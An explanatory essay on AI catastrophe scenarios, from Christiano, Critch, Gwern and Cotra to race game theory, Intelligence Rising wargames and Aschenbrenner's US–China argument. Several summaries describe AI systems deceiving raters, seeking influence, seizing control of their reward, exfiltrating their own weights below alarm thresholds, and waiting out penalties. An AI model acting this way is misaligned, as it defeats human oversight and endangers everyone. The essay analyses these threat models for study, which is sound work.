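# US–China rivalry as the driver of AI catastrophe scenarios since 2023

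## Catastrophe stories with unnamed companies, up to 2023

An AI catastrophe scenario is a written account of how advanced artificial intelligence could kill people on a vast scale or take control of the future away from them. In the strict sense, a scenario is dated and goes step by step, and its author offers it as a forecast, a warning or a recommendation. Many come from alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Since 2024 the best-known scenarios have centered on a contest between the United States and China. Earlier stories were mostly about unnamed or invented companies, with governments in minor roles, and few gave dates.

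*What 2026 looks like* (2021), by Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, made the fullest case for writing such stories. He thought that serious discussion of AI's future stays abstract, and that authors who have to describe a particular year often learn that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed. He also thought most authors choose an ending first and work backwards from it, so he wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 as its continuation, and carried on year by year.

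Each detail added to a catastrophe story makes the whole story less likely to come true. Kokotajlo fully expected the real world to diverge quickly from his version, and Paul Christiano conceded in *What failure looks like* (2019) that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." Writing out the steps is still useful, mainly because a reader who finds the ending absurd has to point to the step that fails.

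### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any mental task a skilled person can. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Many authors expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, because AGI could do AI research and so produce better AI researchers. They call this an intelligence explosion. It would still need compute, the chips and processing power that run the AI and train its successors.

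Misalignment means that an AI has goals other than those its makers intended. It can happen because developers adjust an enormous set of numbers until a modern AI system scores well on its training tasks, rather than writing in its goals, and quite different goals can produce the same score. Those numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Someone who can't get the weights can try distillation, training another model on the first one's outputs to copy its abilities.

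The later stories, about states, use several more terms. A lead is how far, in months, one side's best AI is ahead of the other's. A decisive advantage is a technical edge large enough to overpower a rival state, even a nuclear-armed one. When Christiano used the phrase in 2019, he meant an AI's edge over all of humanity. A government project is AGI development that a state runs or takes over, and writers often compare it with the Manhattan Project. The race narrative is the claim that the US and China are racing to AGI and that the winner gains lasting dominance. A verified slowdown is an agreement to limit AI progress in which each side can check that the other is complying.

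### Disaster through ordinary competition

Christiano, who had helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, told a story in which no single company matters. Machine learning spreads through the whole economy because it works, and it works best on goals that people can measure over short periods. He contrasted this with the usual picture of a malicious machine that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone.

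The measurable goal is usually a stand-in for the real one. A police force can count reported crimes far more easily than it can tell how much crime it prevented. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies to improve whichever measure its owners choose, and some of those strategies raise the number without achieving the real goal. So the police end up creating a false sense of security and suppressing complaints. Companies make their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors own more and more on paper, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world.

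People notice this, and for a while they patch it with better measures and ad hoc rules. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to patch themselves, so they hand the patching to machine learning as well, with its own measurable target. Christiano doubted there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

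The second half of Christiano's story is more violent. Training keeps systems that score well, and a system that seeks influence for its own sake would score well because doing the job is a good way to gain influence. Screening for good behaviour would then mostly select systems that appear to behave well. He said he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. If it did so routinely, they would stay useful until the world depended on them too heavily to survive many of them failing together. A shock, such as a serious cyberattack or a conflict between states, would then set off those failures.

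Christiano's 2019 story has only one other line about states, which says that some may seriously slow down but would rapidly fall behind "economically and militarily." That is more or less the argument of the later race stories. He also did not think that more competent institutions would be a sure way out. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), a companion piece, describes a society that handles AI better than he expected and a technical problem somewhat harder than he expected, and the outcome is still worse than his real forecast.

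Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) centres on competition. "Multipolar" means that several powers have AI and none is dominant. Critch listed race dynamics between companies and nations among his research interests. In his main story, the Production Web, rival technology firms sell software that helps managers run a company, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that hold back on automation lose ground, so nearly all of them automate, and the most automated ones begin to trade mainly with one another.

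Their goal is roughly to maximise production, though an opaque set of numbers produced by training determines what they do. Goods become cheap and plentiful, which protects the companies because antitrust regulators look for harm to consumers and find none. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, the factories are too well defended and supply too many basic needs for anyone to shut them down. The machines then use up the farmland, the drinking water and finally the oxygen.

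Critch told this story four times with different details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, self-running trading organisations that deal in a digital currency bring about the catastrophe in little more than a year. The ending stays the same because, he argues, the pressure to produce does not depend on which firm takes which step. He compares the firms to a group walking to a restaurant, where one distracted walker soon catches up with the rest and it can be easier to redirect the whole group than to hold back one member. If he is right, fixing or shutting down a single company's AI would achieve little unless someone also eased the competition.

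The firms' goal is the weak point of this scenario. If a company's software really served its shareholders, it's not obvious why it would keep building factories while the shareholders ran out of food, or why it wouldn't tell the board what was happening. One reply is that boards give up the check-ins themselves, because software that stops to consult directors makes a company slower than its competitors. That reply depends heavily on boards being unable to make a deal with one another or lobby for a law that would slow them all equally.

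In the version where the banks automate too, governments do respond, and regulators demand reports on what the companies are spending and why. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the automated firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries follow them or lose significance. A shutdown would mean civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Critch also wrote a very short piece, "Flash War", in which the only actors are states. Country A and Country B each build AI to watch the other's arsenal and set it to answer any attack with annihilation, and one day a malfunction kills everyone. A variant with human operators ends the same way, because the faulty system gives them false information and their orders are to retaliate. But the AI in that story is an alarm system, and neither country is trying to build AGI.

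### Disaster from a single training run

The writer Gwern Branwen went to the other extreme in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story based on real machine-learning research of the time. A lone researcher at the fictional company "MoogleBook" needs error bars for a paper, so he starts a training run and goes out for the night. By three in the morning, the model has formed a concept of itself as a program in training, with a reward it could set itself if it controlled the computers. It has also read an old internet tale about an evil AI called Clippy, whose situation closely matches its own.

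The model gets out through a badly written website and copies its own weights to an outside server. The 50-terabyte transfer is too small to set off an alarm at MoogleBook. Over the next few days the model steals cryptocurrency, buys compute with it, and infects about a billion devices through a flaw in Linux. The story ends with nanomachines loose on humanity and the world's remaining nuclear missiles in the air. Of the five stories here, this is the only one in which the theft of model weights is central to the plot. The model steals the weights itself, whereas in the best-known later scenarios a foreign state does.

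Nobody stops it because nobody is looking, even though this story has more AI regulation than the other four. After an earlier accident, the Taipei Entente requires developers to report any training run above 50,000 petaflop-days, a measure of total computation. Reporting requires a month's notice and an ethics board, which would make the researcher miss his deadline, so he is happy that his run falls below the threshold. A national laboratory has a much larger model called LevAIthan, designed so that humans can audit every step of its reasoning. LevAIthan detects the outbreak, and its report reads "push the big red button now, you monkeys." The managers order a second run to rule out a false alarm, but drones controlled by the escaped model wreck the machine before that run can finish.

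The story is better than its jokes suggest because both safeguards are sensible. A compute threshold catches large training runs but misses a small one that gets lucky, and a model that waits for human auditors is slower than one that doesn't. The story may not prove much, though, since Gwern grants that a model of that size had little chance of making the leap.

In July 2022, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also followed one company and one model in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. The fictional company, Magma, isn't careless in any ordinary sense. It trains a model named Alex to predict text and video, then to imitate people using a computer. Magma then uses reinforcement learning, in which human raters and automatic tests score Alex's work on a wide range of tasks and training pushes it towards higher scores. Alex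 becomes a capable planner that knows it is a machine-learning model and knows a lot about the people who rate it.

Cotra then argues that the highest-scoring strategy is to do whatever looks good to the raters, even when it isn't what they intended. For example, raters who hold a false belief give higher scores to answers that share it. Magma can hire more thoughtful raters or set traps, but this only changes what a model must do to look good. Honesty could at best score equally well, and only if training never rewarded a lie. Some researchers had told her that training might favour honesty anyway because it is simpler or more natural. She found their arguments unconvincing and thought it dangerous to rely on them. This is probably the most disputable part of her story.

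In the laboratory the damage is small. Then Magma sets hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on research, including research into better chips and a better Alex, and an intelligence explosion follows. Staff can follow what happens in the data centre about as well as someone from 1700 could follow a sped-up film of everything up to 2022. They keep scoring Alex by rough signs such as rising profits. Eventually Alex's surest way to get a high score is to seize control of the scoring, and Cotra argues that almost any other goal that training might have left in Alex would also give it a reason to seize control. If Magma catches a premature attempt and penalises it, the penalty mainly trains Alex to wait for a better opportunity.

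The story assumes that Magma won't stop. Cotra claims that a takeover is more likely than not if companies race forward without pausing, if this kind of training scales far enough, and if safety work covers only day-to-day behaviour. She said she adopted the first and last conditions to see the danger clearly. She mentioned in passing that, if very powerful AI is possible, she herself expected "someone - perhaps an authoritarian government" to race for it, and everyone else to feel some pressure to get there first. She thought that people across the world might manage to coordinate, given a lot of preparation.

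### A dated story with real names

Kokotajlo's own contribution differs from the others and is the closest in form to what came later. It runs year by year from 2022 to 2026 and names countries as well as companies, including OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind. By 2024 the US and China are fighting over chips with export controls and tariffs, although this hardly slows hardware progress. The Chinese Communist Party, pleased with its AI propaganda, brings forward its estimate of when it could safely annex Taiwan.

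Yet the rivalry drives none of the plot. Companies build bigger models because customers and investors pay for them. Before the story breaks off, public debate deteriorates. AI-written persuasion and automatic censorship split the internet into four territories, one of them under the Chinese party and one under Putin, and Western politicians, shaped by this environment, govern badly. In 2025 researchers find that some AIs will press a "kill all humans" button in a contrived test, but other contrived tests show the opposite, and the warning changes few minds.

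The story stops in 2026 with no catastrophe, and many readers took it for a mild story. Kokotajlo later explained that his unfinished draft for 2027, which he had found difficult and confusing to write, included an AI takeover. He returned to that year with co-authors in *AI 2027* (April 2025). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged his earlier forecasts remarkably good, with a few misses. The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, well before it did so in the story, where the restrictions were the one piece of great-power conflict. The rise in AI propaganda that was supposed to paralyse governments had not happened by 2025.

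### Who builds, what fails, and why nobody stops

| Story | Who builds the AI | What goes wrong | Why nobody stops it | What states do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2019 | The whole economy | Systems chase measurable stand-ins for human goals; some seek influence | No clear moment of alarm; the fixes become automatic too | Those that brake fall behind; a war may start the collapse |
| Critch, 2021 | Many competing firms | Automated companies stop serving people and use up what humans need to live | Firms that hold back lose ground | Loosen rules to attract firms; in "Flash War", destroy each other by accident |
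| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Real, named companies | AI persuasion wrecks public debate; takeover only in the unpublished draft | Ambiguous warnings, paralysed politics | US–China fight over chips, as background |
| Gwern, 2022 | One researcher at "MoogleBook" | A model escapes and spreads | Nobody is watching; the run is too small to report | Set a reporting threshold; run a cautious model that is too slow |
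| Cotra, 2022 | One company, "Magma" | A model learns to look good to its raters, then takes control | By assumption; the evidence also stays ambiguous | Almost nothing; one remark about an authoritarian government |

In the first three rows, work continues because of market pressure. In Gwern's story it continues out of ignorance, and in Cotra's out of ignorance and an assumption that she herself points out. Governments pass rules that are too loose, come too slowly, or set the line in the wrong place. None of the five authors describes a state racing another to AGI, though three wrote a sentence or two that could have been developed into such a story.

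Neither ignorance nor lost profit explains well why companies would continue once the people in charge believe the danger is real. By then they are no longer ignorant, and lost profit is a weak reason for executives to risk everyone's lives, including their own. A government can also order every firm on its territory to pause at once, so that none loses ground to the others. Critch began to answer this. He cited earlier formal work on races to the bottom, in which a company that keeps its safety standards falls behind those that drop them, and his countries that compete for automated firms extend the same logic to governments. But he gave the argument only a few lines, and by the end of 2022 the stories still did not explain well why a company that saw the danger would not stop, or why its government would not force it to.

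## How a race can lower safety: models and games before 2024

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, formally explains why a developer might see the danger and carry on. In its model, the competitors know that cutting corners on safety makes disaster more likely, and all of them would do better if nobody did it, but they cut corners anyway.

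### The model

In one model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and a ceiling μ, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Once a team has won, the losers' safety levels don't affect the probability of disaster.

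A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe win. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins. For a team with e = 1, a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. That is a strong view, but some critics think race stories push governments towards it.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all n teams choose the same safety level s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was fairly close to the real position of AI researchers, who know their resources but not how hard the problem is.

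Suppose one team shaves a tiny amount ε off its safety. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it, because the AI works with probability s either way and the team gains e if the AI is its own. So the gain is εse/μ. The cost is an extra ε of disaster risk, which the team bears only if it wins, so on average the cost is ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

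s = μ/(ne),

or at s = 1 wherever the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, both choose s = 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 0.5. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, since it wins half the time and its AI works half the time. If both chose total safety, each would expect 0.5. They can't reach that outcome by choosing separately, because a team that expects its rival to be completely safe does better by being slightly less safe. Both choosing s = 0.5 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

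If enmity falls to 0.6, safety rises to about 0.83 and the risk of disaster drops to about 0.17. With full enmity and a third team, the risk rises to about 0.67. A higher ceiling on skill, μ, lowers the risk, because the race then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

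| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 teams, e = 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 3 teams, e = 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Knowledge raises the risk in every row. It also removes much of the benefit of lower enmity, which cuts the risk by two thirds when the teams are ignorant but by much less when they aren't.

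A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk when it is weak. With two teams and full enmity, a team's safety level is half its capability, so even the strongest possible team takes only half of the possible precautions. People seem to behave somewhat like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's previous move.

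When every team has full information, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level s depends on Δ, its margin over the runner-up. The runner-up could overtake by dropping its own safety Δ below the leader's, for a payoff of s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it stayed put. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader chose a higher safety level than that, the runner-up would want to overtake. A bigger margin therefore lets the leader choose more safety, an early form of the later argument that a country with a comfortable lead can be careful.

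In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes about Chinese AI, used another result from the same paper to question whether a large American lead makes AI safer. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take big risks and the winner among many teams is rarely weak. The result is correct, but at full enmity, five teams are safer than two only once μ passes about 7.3, when the risk with two teams is already down to about 2.5 percent. Ding's doubt may still be justified, but this result supports it only in races that were already fairly safe.

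The finding that ignorance is safest also depends on the model's assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In that model, a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. The results probably differ because long-term restraint depends on each side seeing that the other is holding back, whereas the teams in the 2013 model choose only once and have nothing to observe.

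### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues listed several simplifications in their model: every team feels the same enmity towards every other, information is either perfect or absent, and the teams go straight to the equilibrium. Later work added repeated moves. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers need many rounds to finish and choose in each round whether to follow safety procedures, which cost money and slow them down.

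Other omissions matter more for a contest between states. A team in the model can't decline to build, steal a rival's work, bomb its data centres or sign a treaty, and someone always finishes. A disaster is also never worse than losing to the bitterest enemy, because both are worth 0 when e = 1. A government might well think human extinction much worse than Chinese or American dominance, and that would change the game a great deal.

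The paper recommended lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Its formulas do not specify what that trust would consist of.

### The Intelligence Rising games

Role-play can include the thefts, treaties and attacks that the equations leave out. Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and others began trying it for AI in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reported on more than 30 events with 3 to 70 players. In almost all the games, players kept putting every resource they could spare into more advanced AI, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had turned out to be dangerous.

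The exercise became a structured game called Intelligence Rising. Teams represent the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, then simultaneously choose two policy actions of any kind and how to divide their research effort, and they may keep any of this secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice, and tracks each team's budget and its soft, military and cyber power. The game's technology tree leads up to an AI that the designers call "radically transformative", roughly AGI. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

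In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling nearly 200 hours. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Blocs usually formed along national lines. In quite a few games the trailing bloc attacked to stop the leader from finishing, most often by cyberattack, sometimes with troops and in a few games with nuclear weapons. In around a third of the most recent games China invaded Taiwan, mainly for its chip factories. The invasions slowed the American teams but did not stop them. Often several teams finished on the final turn. Each rolled dice separately for safety, and one bad roll was enough to cause a bad outcome.

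Few games produced a treaty to slow down or to build the AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with serious research capacity cheated. Games ended better when states started cooperating early or when players paused before reaching AGI, though the paper suggests that such a pause is less realistic.

In almost every endgame, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the chance to delay because of safety concerns, and no team ever took it. Many of these players knew the arguments about AI risk well, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI or AI governance or were training to. But a bad roll only gave the game an unhappy ending, and a real president might think longer.

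Much of the rest is weaker evidence than one might expect from 43 games. The three facilitators designed the game, decided the outcomes and co-wrote the paper. They filled in the written record for only 17 games, and the patterns they report come more from memory and discussion than from counts. They deliberately made AI progress fast. Teams could also win by gaining power over others, so attacks by the runner-up are partly a product of the rules. The facilitators found that players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one. But most players were Europeans and North Americans, who were less comfortable in Chinese roles, so this finding is better evidence of how such people see China than of how careful its government is.

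Avin and colleagues support role-play over armchair guessing by citing experiments on forecasting decisions in conflicts. People who imagined themselves in each party's place forecast badly, even if they were experts, while people who took on the roles and dealt with one another did much better. Researchers could score those forecasts because they knew the real decisions, which nobody can yet do for a race to AGI. The games are good for finding moves that a model's author didn't think of, such as an attack by the losing side, but poor for estimating how likely any of those moves is.

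### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust problem

In Intelligence Rising, treaties failed because players cheated even when everyone would have been better off if all had complied. Someone might cheat on such a deal for two different reasons, which call for different remedies.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither built. A promise to hold back is therefore worthless without a penalty for breaking it. In a trust problem, which game theorists call a stag hunt, each side wants to hold back if the other will, and builds only out of fear that the other will build. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a rabbit each.

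The same race can be either, depending on the risk. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), by a philosophy teacher, sets out a simple version. Two countries choose whether to build superintelligence. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The winner takes from the loser as much as it gains, and a disaster ruins both. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9. Country A's average payoffs are then:

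| What happens | 5% risk of disaster | 20% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Only B builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

If the chance of disaster is 5 percent, A should build whatever B does, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 20 percent, A should build only if B does, which makes it a trust problem. The switch happens at W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a disaster. That is 10 percent in this example, but it would be 1 percent if disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if they were equal. Surprisingly, the switching point doesn't depend on how much a country fears losing, even though much of the case for racing rests on that fear.

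*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues, without estimating the risk of disaster, that the US and China face a trust problem. It starts from the usual argument for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. If so, an AI able to overpower a nuclear state could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. A rival that expected to be overpowered would also have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. So anyone who accepts the premise of the race should see that even the leader is in great danger, and should prefer that both sides hold back.

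### When finishing first is no prize

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made the underlying point at the end of 2022, before the best-known US–China scenarios existed. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she compared an ordinary arms race with a "suicide race", in which everything is destroyed if anyone builds. In a suicide race, a rival's plans give a player no reason to hurry. When she set the chance of destruction at 50 percent, the race became a trust problem. In TIME the following year, she described people crossing thin ice, one of whom wants to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than someone else.

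In April 2026, Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* restated the argument with an analogy in which several cities hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. The cities are in a race in the sense that matters only if the first to get its horse inside is better off for it, and nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Grace argues that people slip from "they are racing" to "racing is in their interest", then use the second claim to justify risking other people's lives and to dismiss negotiation as hopeless.

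She is right that behaviour doesn't prove incentives, but the second table above contains part of a good answer to her. To justify racing, finishing first only has to be better than letting the other side finish first. At 20 percent risk, A would much prefer that nobody build, but once B is certain to build, A does better by building too (−1.80 against −2.60). Grace heard a version of this from friends, who argued that the race is worth running if there is a small chance of surviving and the other side's values are worse. Hunter Ash, whom the philosophy teacher's post quotes, adds that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

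*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2013 model so that a catastrophe can be worse than losing. Each state chooses between racing, with an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing. Depending on the size of the leader's margin and how bad a catastrophe would be, both states pause, both race, or each pauses only if it trusts the other to. Both race when they are nearly level and don't fear catastrophe enough. In a fourth outcome, called subversion, the leader prefers to pause but the laggard races anyway, because the leader's caution gives it a small chance to overtake. Good information and goodwill on the leader's side are then not enough to stop the laggard from racing.

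Grace has replies to some of this, including a model in which the rival puts all its effort into speed and none into safety, and half of any safety work one side does also benefits the other. Even there, a player does best by putting everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. But this result depends on the rival using the safety research, which her friends doubted it would do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that builds because it expects its rival to build may be causing the rival to do so.

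On balance, the answer to Grace is a good argument against one country stopping alone while its rival carries on, but a much weaker one against trying for a joint halt. Both sides would want to keep a joint halt if the risk were high enough and each could see that the other was complying. Katzke and Futerman were optimistic about verifying this because they expected a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI and to stand apart from the rest of the economy. That seems doubtful, since the companies with the strongest AI sell it for ordinary work and develop its successors in the same data centres.

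## Situational Awareness names the rival, June 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner thought a joint halt had almost no chance of lasting. In his June 2024 online essay *Situational Awareness*, he argued that the United States had to reach superintelligence well ahead of China, and that a long lead was also the best protection against an accident.

He was German-born, in his early twenties, and had worked for the philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. The Decoder reports that he disputed this account, saying he had only shared a largely harmless document with three outside researchers and had earlier warned the company about gaps in its security.

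In the 165-page essay, Aschenbrenner extrapolates trends in compute and algorithms to AGI by about 2027. In his scenario, millions of copies of that AGI then do AI research, leading to superintelligence within about a year. He also discusses electricity, the theft of AI secrets, alignment and China, and forecasts that the US government will end up running AGI development. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, called the essay a useful synthesis of what people in Silicon Valley were telling one another, but warned that it relied on a lot of speculation. Like Christiano, Critch and Cotra before him, Aschenbrenner wrote a warning, but he also wanted the United States to win.

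He then bet on his forecast by launching a hedge fund in 2024, also called Situational Awareness, on the premise that AI would drive global market returns for a decade, as Buchwald (2026) recounts in *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*. Fortune (2025) put its size at $1.5 billion, and by mid-2026 it was many times larger. That July, AI shares fell, banks demanded cash against the fund's borrowing, and it sold most of its public shares to the investment firm Citadel. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (November 2026) reports that the fund was still up 88.5 percent for the year through September. Because he profits when AI companies gain, he had a financial interest in telling governments to hurry. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but the fund's results neither support nor undermine his claims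 about China.

### The 2027 date

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, thought 2027 was much too early, citing a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that work like their own would be automated by 2060. He argued that the date mattered a great deal for policy because leaders who believe a struggle for survival will end in three years can justify almost anything, and he gave the red scares and the domino theory of the Cold War as precedents. Ten more years, he thought, would leave time for alignment research and for building trust between governments.

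He was right that the policy depends on the date, but his technical evidence has not held up. He wrote in August 2024 that language models can't reason, and the next month OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) credits Aschenbrenner with predicting such models before any existed. Aschenbrenner also expected models to master GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, within a generation or two. The best score was 60 percent when he wrote, and by May 2026 it was above 94 percent.

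The forecast of AGI by 2027 is still unresolved. The China argument could hold even if AGI arrives later, because it depends on how fast AI improves once it does its own research and on how far apart the two countries are at that point. But a delay could change which country is ahead, since China would have longer to build its own chips.

### A decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner's argument in *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China, starts from the claim that whoever leads on superintelligence will completely dominate everyone else. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and attackers would normally need three to five times as many troops to overcome its defences. The American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks, but won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000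 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of such progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the coalition's did.

The sums work for the longer leads. If a century of progress takes ten years, each month of lead is worth ten months of technology. Faster explosions make each month worth more:

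| Lead on superintelligence | Century in 10 years | Century in 5 years | Century in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.7 years of technology | 3.3 years | 8.3 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 40 years | 100 years |

For a two-month lead to match the technological gap in the Gulf War, a century of progress would have to take ten months or less. Yet Aschenbrenner also thinks that "mere months" could be decisive without that much accumulated technology, because the first superintelligence might shut down a rival's forces by hacking, or threaten its leaders with small numbers of drones, before anyone had rebuilt an army. He offers no precedent for this, though much of his later argument depends on it.

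New weapons also have to be built after they are designed, and the coalition had spent years building its aircraft and training the crews. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to cut that time, with economies growing by tens of percent a year. But China could enter the same boom a little later. At 30 percent annual growth, a country two years ahead of an otherwise equal rival would have an economy 1.69 times as large, and a country two months ahead would have one about 4.5 percent larger.

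Aschenbrenner claims that the advantage would hold even against a nuclear power. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the arsenal, and factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, object that many of China's nuclear systems are off the network and hard to disrupt with cyber operations or AI-directed attacks. This objection addresses hacking well but is weaker against drones and interceptors.

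Drones and interceptors would have to be nearly perfect to defend against a nuclear attack. Aschenbrenner's example of superior defence is Iran's attack on Israel, in which the defenders stopped "99%" of 300 missiles. The remaining three, if nuclear, could destroy three cities. A superintelligence might build a much better defence than Israel had, but a president would still have to risk several cities on a system that nobody had tried in a real war.

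In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, names *Situational Awareness* and *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as the two documents that did most to spread the case for racing. He thinks advocates of racing conflate four claims: that an AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, that it would be good for the US to get it first, that the US can get it soon enough to make racing worthwhile, and that racing is still the best bet once rivals react. He mainly doubts that the US can get it soon enough. The US was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but it still failed to install or keep the governments it wanted.

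Those wars are an imperfect comparison, because the US fought them with a fraction of its strength, and a government that believed its survival was at stake would fight differently. Beating an army is also easier than running a country, and the coalition of 1991 succeeded partly because it only wanted Iraq out of Kuwait. But Aschenbrenner wants China to live under safety rules that the US leads and enforces, which is closer to the task the US failed at in Afghanistan.

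Mateusz has a better precedent in the 1950s, when the US was well ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons and had a strong reason to stop Moscow from catching up, but did not attack. If a lead on superintelligence fell short of total dominance, an American president would probably face the same choice and would also have to consider China's nuclear arsenal.

### How China could catch up

In 2024, Aschenbrenner judged the best Chinese models to be at most level with America's second tier. He expected that to change once the Communist Party "wakes up" to AGI. He thought China had a clear way to catch up despite export controls on chips, by building more than the US and stealing what it couldn't invent.

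He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip gave a third to half the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip, but thought China could pay the difference. Manufacturing the processor accounts for less than 5 percent of what Nvidia charges for it, and processors make up 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre. Tripling the manufacturing cost would therefore add at most about 6 percent to the cost of a data centre, or about 24 percent if memory and packaging costs also tripled. This holds only if China can make the chips in large numbers, which he called an open question.

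Aschenbrenner expected electricity to become the scarce input. He thought a trillion-dollar computing cluster would need 100 gigawatts, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the US has in total.

The US was strongest in algorithms, and Aschenbrenner thought this advantage might soon be worth as much as having a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. He also thought the labs' security was so weak that China could steal the algorithms, or steal the weights of a finished AGI and start its own intelligence explosion. He rejected the objection that stolen methods are useless without hands-on experience, arguing that Chinese labs already knew how to manage huge training runs and that someone could explain the rest in a one-hour call.

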